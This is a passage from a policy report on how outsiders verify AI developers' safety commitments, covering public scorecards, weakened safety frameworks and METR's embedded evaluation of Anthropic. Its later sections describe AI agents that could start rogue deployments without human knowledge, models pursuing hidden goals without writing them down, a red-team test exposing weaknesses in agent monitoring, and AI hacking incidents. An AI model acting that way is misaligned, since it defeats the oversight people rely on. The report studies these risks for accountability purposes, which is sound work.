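The arrangements had taken more than a year, and Geneva Call's president said the delay had made it harder to establish who was responsible. The Front had agreed to verification in principle when it signed the deed, but not to a date. An AI developer can cause the same problem by promising access to outside evaluators without a deadline, as three companies did after the Bletchley summit.

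### The withdrawals

In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the treaty because of the threat from Russia, and Finland announced in April that it would leave too. The three Baltic states left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. These were the first withdrawals from the treaty. Poland plans to buy almost 15 million antipersonnel mines from domestic manufacturers, and Finland plans to start producing one million in 2028. Poland's deputy defence minister said Poland would lay the mines only if there were a realistic threat of Russian aggression, according to The Independent's *Poland withdraws from treaty banning antipersonnel mines*.

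With Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga joining, the treaty still has 162 members. But 35 states are outside it, including the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan. Campaigners can report on those countries but cannot accuse them of breaking the treaty, because they are not bound by it.

Better monitoring would probably not have prevented the withdrawals. The five governments hid nothing, gave the required six months' notice and had to obey the treaty until they left. They had also taken part in the treaty's meetings and condemned Russia's use of mines.

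Campaigners had evidence that might have changed the decision. In January 2024, Latvia's armed forces had advised against leaving the treaty, and that December the commander of Estonia's forces told a parliamentary committee there was no current military need to leave. Finland's forces had written in 2022 that they did not consider antipersonnel mines a critical capability. At least 22 member states expressed concern, and more than 80,000 people signed a petition.

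None of this outweighed the war in neighbouring Ukraine. In UNN's *Poland officially withdraws from the Ottawa Convention*, the Polish lawmaker Joanna Kluzik-Rostkowska argues that Ukraine slowed the Russian advance with almost three million antipersonnel mines. That figure is hard to reconcile with the stock of nearly 3.4 million that Ukraine last reported, but the argument was influential in Warsaw. The Monitor's thorough reporting of Russian mine use may even have helped those who wanted to leave the treaty, because it showed that Russia was using a weapon its neighbours had given up.

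The treaty's exit rules probably mattered more than its monitoring. If a country is at war when its six months' notice ends, it remains bound until the war is over, so a government that fears invasion has a reason to leave while still at peace. Finland's prime minister said the country faced no immediate military threat but wanted to be able to prepare. The notice period still gave other governments and campaigners time to object. The Seoul commitments on AI require no such notice before a company weakens its safety framework.

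## Public trackers and scorecards of AI companies

Several small non-profits compare what AI companies have promised with what they publish, much as Landmine Monitor does for governments. Nearly all their evidence comes from the companies' own websites, so each company decides how much the non-profits can see.

### Who has published a safety framework

The deadline for the Seoul signatories' safety frameworks was 10 February 2025. Nine days later The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, announced grades for the sixteen original signatories. Its Seoul Commitment Tracker covers whether each company published a policy and how well that policy meets each part of the commitment. Anthropic received the best grade, a B-, and six companies received an F. Ten companies, including Meta, xAI and Mistral AI, had not publicly fulfilled every part. The group also found all the risk thresholds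 vague, even those of OpenAI and Microsoft.

METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, keeps a list of the published frameworks and compares their contents, but does not grade them. In December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve, from Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. These companies are ten of the original sixteen signatories and two of the four that joined later.

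Six signatories had published no safety framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) still had no framework in mid-2026, nearly a year and a half after the deadline.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) checks the twelve frameworks for nine elements. Two of these match the Seoul promise to stop if a model's risk can't be controlled. Nine frameworks contain conditions for halting deployment, and eight contain conditions for halting development. By METR's count, only six of the twenty signatories had frameworks containing both: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft.

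METR records only whether a safety framework contains a given element, so a weak clause counts the same as a strong one. It says that listing a framework is not an endorsement. METR also has some stake in these frameworks, since it introduced the idea in 2023.

### Three scorecards

AI Lab Watch is the work of one researcher, Zach Stein-Perlman (2025), who worries that powerful AI could cause an existential catastrophe. He lists actions that would make AI development safer and scores companies on how far they have taken them. In July 2025 he covered seven companies. Google DeepMind scored highest on planning for the possibility that dangerous abilities arrive soon, with 26%, while Anthropic scored 14% and OpenAI 0%. He last updated the site in September 2025.

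In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman wrote that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and mostly saw the site as a collection of information. A reader commenting on the post asked what a score of 37% would actually mean, which is a fair question about every scorecard in this section.

SaferAI, one of the civil society bodies that endorsed the Paris Call, rates only the frameworks themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores all twelve on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company states the most harm it would accept from each type of risk, perhaps as a number of deaths. A framework gets 0% if it doesn't mention the subject and 100% if it meets the highest standard, and tentative wording such as "we may consider" scores lower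 than "we will".

Anthropic scored 34% and OpenAI 33%, the median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The researchers accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But a company that copied its rivals' best provision on every criterion would have scored 51%, so the low scores are not simply due to an impossible standard. The study assessed Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company has since replaced. SaferAI updated its online ratings in July 2026.

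The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, has the broadest scorecard. Its staff collect evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and harm that has already happened. They use company documents, press reports, published safety tests and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. Seven outside experts then grade the companies in the areas they know about, weighting the indicators as they see fit, and the institute averages the grades.

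The latest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) came out in July and uses evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic came first with a C+, or 2.66 on a scale where an A is 4.0. OpenAI scored 2.28, which the institute calls a C in one place and a C+ in another. Google DeepMind got a C, Meta a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. On plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, no company scored above a D+.

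Two of the ten indicators on information sharing concern the institute's own activities. One is whether a company answered the institute's questionnaire. The other is whether the company endorsed an October 2025 statement the institute organised, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A company could be completely open about its work and still disagree with the ban.

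### The White House commitments of 2023

The most detailed study of whether AI companies kept their commitments covers an older set, the eight voluntary commitments made to the Biden White House. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made them in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed that September, and Apple in July 2024. The commitments included testing their models, sharing information about risks and protecting model weights, the files that make up a trained model. The White House set up no way to monitor compliance.

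Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on an excerpt from the text. They used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, not leaks or press reports. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues. That agreement rate is modest, because about half of the final answers were yes, and two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time.

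The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it also had the least time. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, took the top six places and averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, where eleven of the sixteen got zero. The average score was 17% according to the study's abstract but 22.9% according to its results section. The difference comes from Palantir, which gets no points in the text but full marks in the tables. The next lowest average, 34%, was for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI.

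The scoring gives companies no credit when the researchers find no relevant evidence. For example, one indicator on model weights covers the companies' promise of a "robust insider threat detection program", meaning a way to catch employees who might steal or leak a model. Anthropic got the point because its safety framework mentioned such a programme. Amazon did not, because the researchers found no evidence specific to its Nova models. Adobe scored zero, with the note "No relevant evidence found".

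Amazon and Adobe may well have had such security programmes without disclosing them, since the details could help a thief. The researchers could not tell whether a company had an undisclosed programme or none at all, and the companies had not promised to describe their security publicly. A score of zero therefore shows only that outsiders could not confirm that a company had kept its promise, not that the company broke it.

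The scoring was generous where a commitment did not apply. Anthropic received all four points for watermarking because it made no models that produce sound or pictures. Without those four indicators, it would have scored 20 out of 26, or 77% instead of 80%. This is partly why watermarking had the highest average of the eight commitments, at 92%. The average was still 84% among the eight companies that made such models.

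### Frameworks that became weaker

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and many other companies modelled theirs on it. The policy committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if its models reached a new level of capability before the required safeguards were ready. The third version, dated 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

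*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, explains Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic argued that if it stopped while others carried on, less responsible developers could take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It also thought the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause.

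Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but turned several stronger ones it had promised for the future into recommendations for the whole industry, including security good enough to stop a foreign government from stealing a model. In exchange, it promised to publish a list of explicitly non-binding safety goals and, every three to six months, its own assessment of how dangerous its models are.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to accept it, mainly because they think an honest account of what a company will do is better than a promise it won't keep. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. The previous version already had a footnote allowing weaker safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protection. They still think that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They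 also point out that the company sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, and that its reports get independent review only in narrow circumstances.

The change gives outside monitors more to read in the risk reports, including about some models that Anthropic uses only internally. However, they can no longer check whether Anthropic keeps its promise to pause, because the change also removed that promise. Monitors also have to keep track of frequent revisions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists six versions up to 2 April 2026, the last of them less than six weeks after the third major rewrite.

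The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. One of its reviewers blamed Anthropic's retreat for undermining frameworks "across the board". That seems too harsh, since Google's February 2025 framework had already said that Google's adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

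xAI's changes are easier to trace because outsiders read its draft. The draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and in July 2025 xAI released a model, Grok 4, whose hacking abilities exceeded them. The final framework, published that August, left those thresholds out. xAI had also promised to share evaluation results, yet it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. Stelling and colleagues cite this as a company failing to follow its own framework, and it is one of the few broken promises that anyone has shown from public documents alone.

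The Seoul commitments let companies weaken their frameworks if they give their reasons. But companies often don't explain their changes clearly, and Stelling and colleagues found that outsiders then struggle to tell whether a company is sensibly updating its framework or backing away from its commitments.

Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have now all endorsed the option of developers pausing together rather than alone. According to the Future of Life Institute, each would pause only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on terms that others could verify. A watchdog could monitor the earlier promise by one company using information available online, but a joint pause depends on a system of international verification that nobody has built.

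### How much a score can tell you

The same company can do well on one scorecard and badly on another.

| Company | White House commitments, to end of 2024 (Wang and colleagues) | Framework (Stelling and colleagues) | Overall, July 2026 (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C or C+ |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
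| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not covered |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not covered |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |
| Mistral | Did not sign | No framework | F |

The scores in the first two columns differ mostly because the studies used different standards. When a promise was vague, Wang and colleagues gave a point for the minimum that could count as keeping it, while Stelling and colleagues compared the frameworks with practice in mature, dangerous industries. Amazon's scores of 67% and 18% are therefore both defensible.

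The scorers also rank companies differently. SaferAI put Meta a point ahead of Google DeepMind, whereas AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework describes specific ways in which its models could contribute to a catastrophe, while Google's relies on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". AI Lab Watch also counts research and other safety work, and Google does more of this than Meta. Reviewers even disagreed about the same document, OpenAI's rewritten framework of April 2025. Stein-Perlman, in *AI Lab Watch*, called it "clearly better", though still totally inadequate, while a reviewer for the Future of Life Institute saw it as a retreat.

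The scorecards share evidence, so agreement between them is less reassuring than it would be if each had collected its own. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and supporting material to grade companies' frameworks, and it also uses AI Lab Watch's record of companies' safety research. Its own panel assigns the grades, but the institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C reflects consensus or a split between a B and a D.

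A more serious problem is that all these methods can measure disclosure instead of safety. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are true. It leaves the security of model weights out of its index because companies rarely disclose enough to judge it. Wang and colleagues found the same lack of disclosure and scored it as zero. Neither approach shows how well a company protects its weights. *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*, a news report by eWeek (2026), sensibly warned business readers that the grades do not certify that any particular model is safe.

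Alibaba Cloud shows that a company's documents and its models' behaviour can differ widely. It got an F for risk assessment, where it had published almost nothing. It got a C- for current harms, where the evidence includes standard safety tests that others can run on its models, and a reviewer called its test results stronger than expected. Of everything in the index, such tests depend least on what a company chooses to write.

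Companies can also write their frameworks to score well. Stelling and colleagues publish suggested improvements for every company on every criterion, which a company could use to manage risk better or only to raise its score. SaferAI itself helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company, which then came third in the study with 24%, ahead of Google and Meta. The researchers disclose this, and the framework may be good. But their method checks whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is good, so a company could gain points for a threshold set too high to catch anything.

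### How companies have responded

There is little evidence that a low score has changed a company's conduct. The best candidate is the publication of whistleblowing policies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) criticised companies for keeping these policies private. Only OpenAI had published its full policy, after the press exposed clauses that stopped staff from criticising the company. A year later, Anthropic had also published its policy. The index may have encouraged this, but nobody has shown that it did, and seven of the nine companies in the 2026 edition still had not published theirs.

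Meta rose from sixth place to fourth between the last two editions of the index, after publishing a more detailed framework. New laws are at least as likely as the index to have prompted Meta to publish it. California and the European Union now expect large developers to have such frameworks, and the institute notes that companies were updating theirs as legal deadlines approached.

Other companies have ignored their grades. The Midas Project listed Mistral as falling short in February 2025, and Mistral still had no framework when it came last in the 2026 index. xAI answered the institute's questionnaire in earlier years but not in 2026, when it fell from fourth place to seventh. Anthropic abandoned its pledge to pause but kept first place and its C+.

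When companies do reply, they tend to dispute what the scorers counted. Google DeepMind told *The Guardian* in July 2025 that the assessments did not cover all its safety work, which is probably true of any assessment based on public information. Several companies have also published their own accounts of how they kept the White House commitments, and Wang and colleagues found some of these too generous. Meta took credit for sharing information about risks because it had published material about its models, but the commitment called for more than public disclosure. Salesforce cited its bug bounty programme but did not say that it covered the company's AI systems. The researchers recommended Anthropic's page to others because it matches each commitment to something the company has done.

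The scorecards may have more influence through the people who use them than directly on the companies. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), published by the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, cites the Seoul tracker in its account of the summit promises. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research which found that a similar index of technology companies' human rights records gave campaigners clear and newsworthy material.

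Regulators could use the trackers more directly. California's law provides for fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework, though it is unclear what would count as a violation. A dated record of what a framework used to contain could help settle that. But the law also gives companies a reason to make their frameworks vaguer, because it is easier to fine a company for breaking the kind of specific promise that earns points from SaferAI.

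## METR's assessments of Anthropic and other developers

While the scorecards depend on what AI companies choose to publish, METR, the non-profit that keeps a list of safety frameworks, has had inside access to several of them. Beth Barnes, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, founded METR in 2022, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* It began by testing models before their release. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes this early work with Anthropic, OpenAI and others as informal pilots.

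METR's access to Anthropic has grown quickly since then. In October 2025 METR was reading documents and interviewing staff, and a year later it had a team of six with company laptops and office space. But Anthropic has had to withhold more as METR has seen more, and in November 2026 Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from a METR report.

### The pilot review of October 2025

On 28 October 2025 Anthropic published its first report on "sabotage risk", the risk that a model will act on its own, against its developer's intentions, in a way that contributes to a later catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that this risk was very low but not negligible. Anthropic wrote the report as practice for duties that its Responsible Scaling Policy might later impose.

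Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report considered nine ways a model could cause a disaster, such as by deliberately doing poor safety research or corrupting its successors' training data. More generally, it claimed that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable on long, complex tasks, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next.

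For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied the unredacted report, a critique by its own stress-testing team, and sample data from earlier tests. METR also interviewed key Anthropic employees and sent the company a checklist of assumptions its assessment would depend on. It asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the work behind it. Anthropic completed the checklist, but METR could not publish the answers.

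The two organisations exchanged drafts. An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant problems and 17 minor ones, while the final version lists three significant and nine minor, partly because Anthropic changed its report in response. The scorecards rarely have this effect, because their writers see a document only after the company has published it.

The main remaining disagreement between METR and Anthropic was about the reasoning that a model writes down as it works through a task. Anthropic's staff treated this text as a good place to look for bad intentions. METR thought that Opus 4 could, in theory, pursue such intentions by something like instinct, without writing them down, but considered this unlikely in such a limited model and agreed that the risk was low.

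Anthropic made only small redactions and marked each one in the text. METR compared the redacted and unredacted versions and judged the redactions reasonable. The only redactions that mattered to METR's conclusions covered how much more computation had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model, and how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic told readers that it had shared this information with METR.

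The review was a serious check on Anthropic's reasoning but a weaker one on its facts, because METR relied on Anthropic to find and supply any further evidence it asked for.

### Four companies in one report

In early 2026 METR examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together, and in May it published the results in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The report covers the AI agents the companies use internally, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. METR had argued since January 2025 that testing models before release was not enough, because a model can be dangerous before the public has it.

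Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited written reasoning. Each company also shared non-public information about what the model could do and how staff used and monitored it. METR then asked whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without any human's knowledge or permission.

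METR concluded that the agents plausibly could have started small rogue deployments in February and March 2026, but could not have made them very robust against security and monitoring. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust in the following months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

Some of the evidence came from a three-week test in which a METR employee played the attacker against some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring agents and, according to METR, found several new weaknesses. Such a test is much better evidence about monitoring than a company's description of it. The test went ahead because an Anthropic employee had proposed it.

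None of the four companies could veto the public report, which METR considered an improvement on earlier arrangements, but each could remove or anonymise its own non-public information. A company could also leave the project silently at any point before approving such information for the report, so readers can't know whether others joined and then dropped out.

METR acknowledged how much its work depends on good relations with the companies. It pushed back on redactions only when it had a fairly strong case. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither easy to defend nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. These choices probably helped keep all four companies participating, but they also make the report nearly useless for judging whether any particular company kept its commitments.

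### The same conclusion for different reasons

METR has also reviewed parts of the regular risk reports that Anthropic promised when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026.

In the February report, Anthropic argued that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. Part of its evidence was a survey of staff about what the models could do. METR found the sample too small and the questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". On that evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion, but it was persuaded by later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

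The August report was longer, at 186 pages. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company raised its rating for misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developer did not intend, from "very low" to "low". METR published its review of the misalignment chapter on 20 October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their review relatively lightweight. They worked only from the internal version of the report, without the wider access Anthropic had announced five days earlier.

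The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out three arguments: that the company's models were unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment was unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe under most of the forms of misalignment it considered. If one of these arguments is wrong, the overall case could still hold as long as the others are right.

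Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk was probably low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's alignment training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

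If a model is safe only because its abilities are limited, later models will be less safe as those abilities improve. Anthropic listed the possibility of sudden changes in ability among the limitations of its argument. By the time METR's review appeared, Anthropic had finished training a newer model than those in the August report, so a rating of "low" could be correct for the models in the report but already out of date.

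The reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report, which suggested that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied. Nobody compiling a scorecard could have discovered this. METR could warn readers that the public report was too reassuring about monitoring, even though it could not show them the examples.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they made only minor changes after its comments and did not alter any conclusions. Anthropic deserves some credit for allowing such a critical review to be published. But a veto makes the published record hard to interpret, because the public sees only the reviews that the developer chose not to block.

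### How fast Anthropic's research is speeding up

AI that speeds up AI research could lead to dangerous abilities before anyone has prepared for them. Anthropic's policy therefore includes a threshold, which Rodriguez describes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* as the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring all of its own AI development. Anthropic revised the threshold between its February and August reports, and said in August that it did not believe its models had reached the threshold.

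From mid-August to late October 2026, METR assessed how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. Anthropic gave it test scores for unreleased models, data on training and interviews with researchers. On 5 November, METR published a review of the August report's chapter on automated research and a separate assessment of the speed-up.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* puts the estimate from test scores alone at 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

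The estimate depends heavily on unreleased models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at released models could still argue that ability had jumped once, with no lasting change in the pace of progress. The unreleased models' scores make that argument much harder to defend.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it, but could not explain why it had lasted. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI, according to Rodriguez.

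Staff who used the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. That is hard to reconcile with models improving only twice as fast, unless other parts of the work slow staff down or staff overestimate how much the model helps them. METR had warned in its review of the February report that people's answers to such questions are unreliable.

In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, Chan and Huamani also report that the speed-up may apply only to well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, and that Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent gains look larger. They add that METR's staff disagreed among themselves about some of the evidence.

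The range of 1.3 to 3 makes it unclear whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate, just short of the threshold of two years of progress in one. A slightly higher estimate would put the company over it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought Anthropic had crossed it by November, but did not present this as METR's official finding.

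Of everything METR has published, this comes closest to verifying a specific commitment, because crossing the threshold should have practical consequences. It also shows the limits of METR's role, since Anthropic still decides whether it has crossed the threshold.

### The missing evidence

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the November assessment. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it included a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

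The redactions covered most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. They also covered METR's analysis of bottlenecks, such as a shortage of computing power, that might slow progress. METR reported that it had found no significant bottlenecks, but readers can't judge how thoroughly it looked or whether they would interpret the evidence differently. Some of the evidence had several plausible interpretations even for the people who saw it. Rodriguez reports that METR itself admits the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal.

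Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a reply that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full, he argued that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and would also help other developers go faster. This concern is reasonable, because publishing ways to speed up AI research would increase the risk METR was investigating. It is also convenient for Anthropic, which would want to keep the details from competitors even if they posed no danger.

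Another remedy, besides publishing everything, is for a second evaluator to see the same evidence and say whether it agrees with METR. This is one reason to have several evaluators at each company, as the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter calls for.

METR's transparency rules place little burden on companies and help readers judge how much to trust a report before reading it. METR published its approach on 14 October 2026, and its reports now begin by stating what the company could redact, whether it did so, and whether the conclusions depend on the missing material. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* adds that METR wants developers to allow prompt publication and private interviews with staff.

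### The terms of 15 October 2026

The day after METR published its approach, Anthropic announced that six METR employees now had company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, roughly equivalent to what its own risk assessors have. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to colleagues who work on alignment. The METR employees do not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture.

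Anthropic can't veto what METR's team publishes about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories that the two sides defined in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing what was removed. CNA reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had both earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, so Anthropic had shifted its position somewhat to accept these terms.

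METR is the only organisation with this level of access. Anthropic has three tiers of evaluator:

1. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons on these terms.
2. Those in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public.
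3. The third tier has similar publication rights to the second and adds employee-like access.

Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists four things that Anthropic thinks an evaluator of frontier models needs: expertise, independence from the company, sufficient access, and freedom to publish. As a first-tier evaluator, SecureBio lacks the freedom to publish, so its review will not meet Anthropic's own standard, however good it is. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards.

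McCandlish said that the November assessment began well before the embedding arrangement and was separate from it. The terms of METR's recent work at Anthropic have varied a good deal:

| Work | What METR could use | What the company could remove or block |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Internal models and non-public information from four companies | Its own non-public information, but not the report |
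| Misalignment review, 20 October 2026 | The internal version of one risk report | Any part, or the whole review; it used neither power |
| Acceleration assessment, 5 November 2026 | Internal data and interviews over 11 weeks | Any non-public information; it removed most of the key evidence |
| Embedded team, announced 15 October 2026 | Employee-like access, with three exclusions | Information in narrow categories, but not a whole report |

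The new terms should lead to fewer redactions, but how many fewer depends on which categories of information Anthropic can redact. Press accounts differ on what these are. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* includes three kinds of information that CNA instead describes as off limits to METR altogether. Anthropic has said that information about computing power and training can be too sensitive to publish. If one of the categories covers this information, Anthropic could remove much of the same evidence again.

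Companies have reason to be careful about what they share, because an evaluator that holds several companies' secrets is an attractive target. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public models and had later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

### Are they like bank examiners?

Anthropic compares the METR team to the resident examiners that regulators place inside the largest banks. The comparison fits the working arrangements well. Someone who is there every week can follow a problem as it develops, ask the people involved about it, and notice when a written account leaves something out.

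METR is at Anthropic by invitation and, unlike a federal bank examiner's agency, can't order the company to do anything. A large American bank can't choose its federal examiners or send them away. Examiners have a statutory right to inspect the bank's affairs and can question its officers under oath. If they find something seriously wrong, their agency can order the bank to stop, fine it, or remove executives.

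METR is freer to publish its findings than American bank regulators, who keep their examination reports and ratings confidential, so the public usually learns little from them until a bank is in trouble. METR can publish criticism while there is still time to act on it. But publicity is also its main source of influence, so redactions weaken it far more than they would weaken a bank examiner.

A regulator's legal powers don't guarantee that problems get fixed. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve concluded that its supervisors had identified problems at the bank but had not done enough to make the bank fix them. Anthropic's arrangement with METR might be better if METR kept its freedom to speak and a regulator had to respond to what METR said.

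### Six people, chosen by the company

Jacob Krell, of the security firm Suzu Labs, thinks the comparison with banks counts against Anthropic. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he argues that six people can't audit a frontier developer, and that large banks have rotating teams of examiners. METR's staff will have to keep up with a huge volume of internal documents while designing their own tests, and will leave some things unexamined. Krell still prefers six people to none, but wants their number to grow as the models become more capable.

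John Strand of Black Hills Information Security was much more enthusiastic in the same article, calling the access exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for. The two views are compatible, because six good researchers can investigate a few important questions thoroughly, as METR did with the speed-up, but can't certify everything else. Adding researchers may be difficult, since Barnes has said that METR struggles to hire enough of them even though it has the money.

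A small team can also prompt a company to check its own records more thoroughly, as METR did before it had examined anything. In July 2026 Anthropic found the first three of the Claude hacking incidents by searching about 141,000 records of test sessions. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff assembling records requested by METR in August noticed that the search had missed some, and these contained a fourth case. The company then scanned about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

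The other common objection is that Anthropic chooses who assesses it. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that companies also keep considerable control over which risks outsiders investigate and what they can see. The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, says METR is too close to Anthropic to be independent. It notes that METR grew out of an organisation led by Paul Christiano, a former colleague of Anthropic's chief executive, and that both METR and Anthropic have links to effective altruism, a movement long concerned with AI risk.

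Such ties are common in a small field and don't show that any finding is wrong. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR takes no payment for its assessments, although companies give it free use of their models. METR has also published conclusions unfavourable to Anthropic. It called the evidence in one risk report inadequate, said that another report could not rule out misalignment, and suggested that the company might have crossed a threshold without recognising it.

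But METR agreed in all of those reviews, and in the 2025 pilot, that the risk from the models was low. It may well have been right each time, but this means nobody has yet seen what would happen if, shortly before an important release, METR judged a model too dangerous to use and Anthropic disagreed.

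## OpenAI's outside assessors

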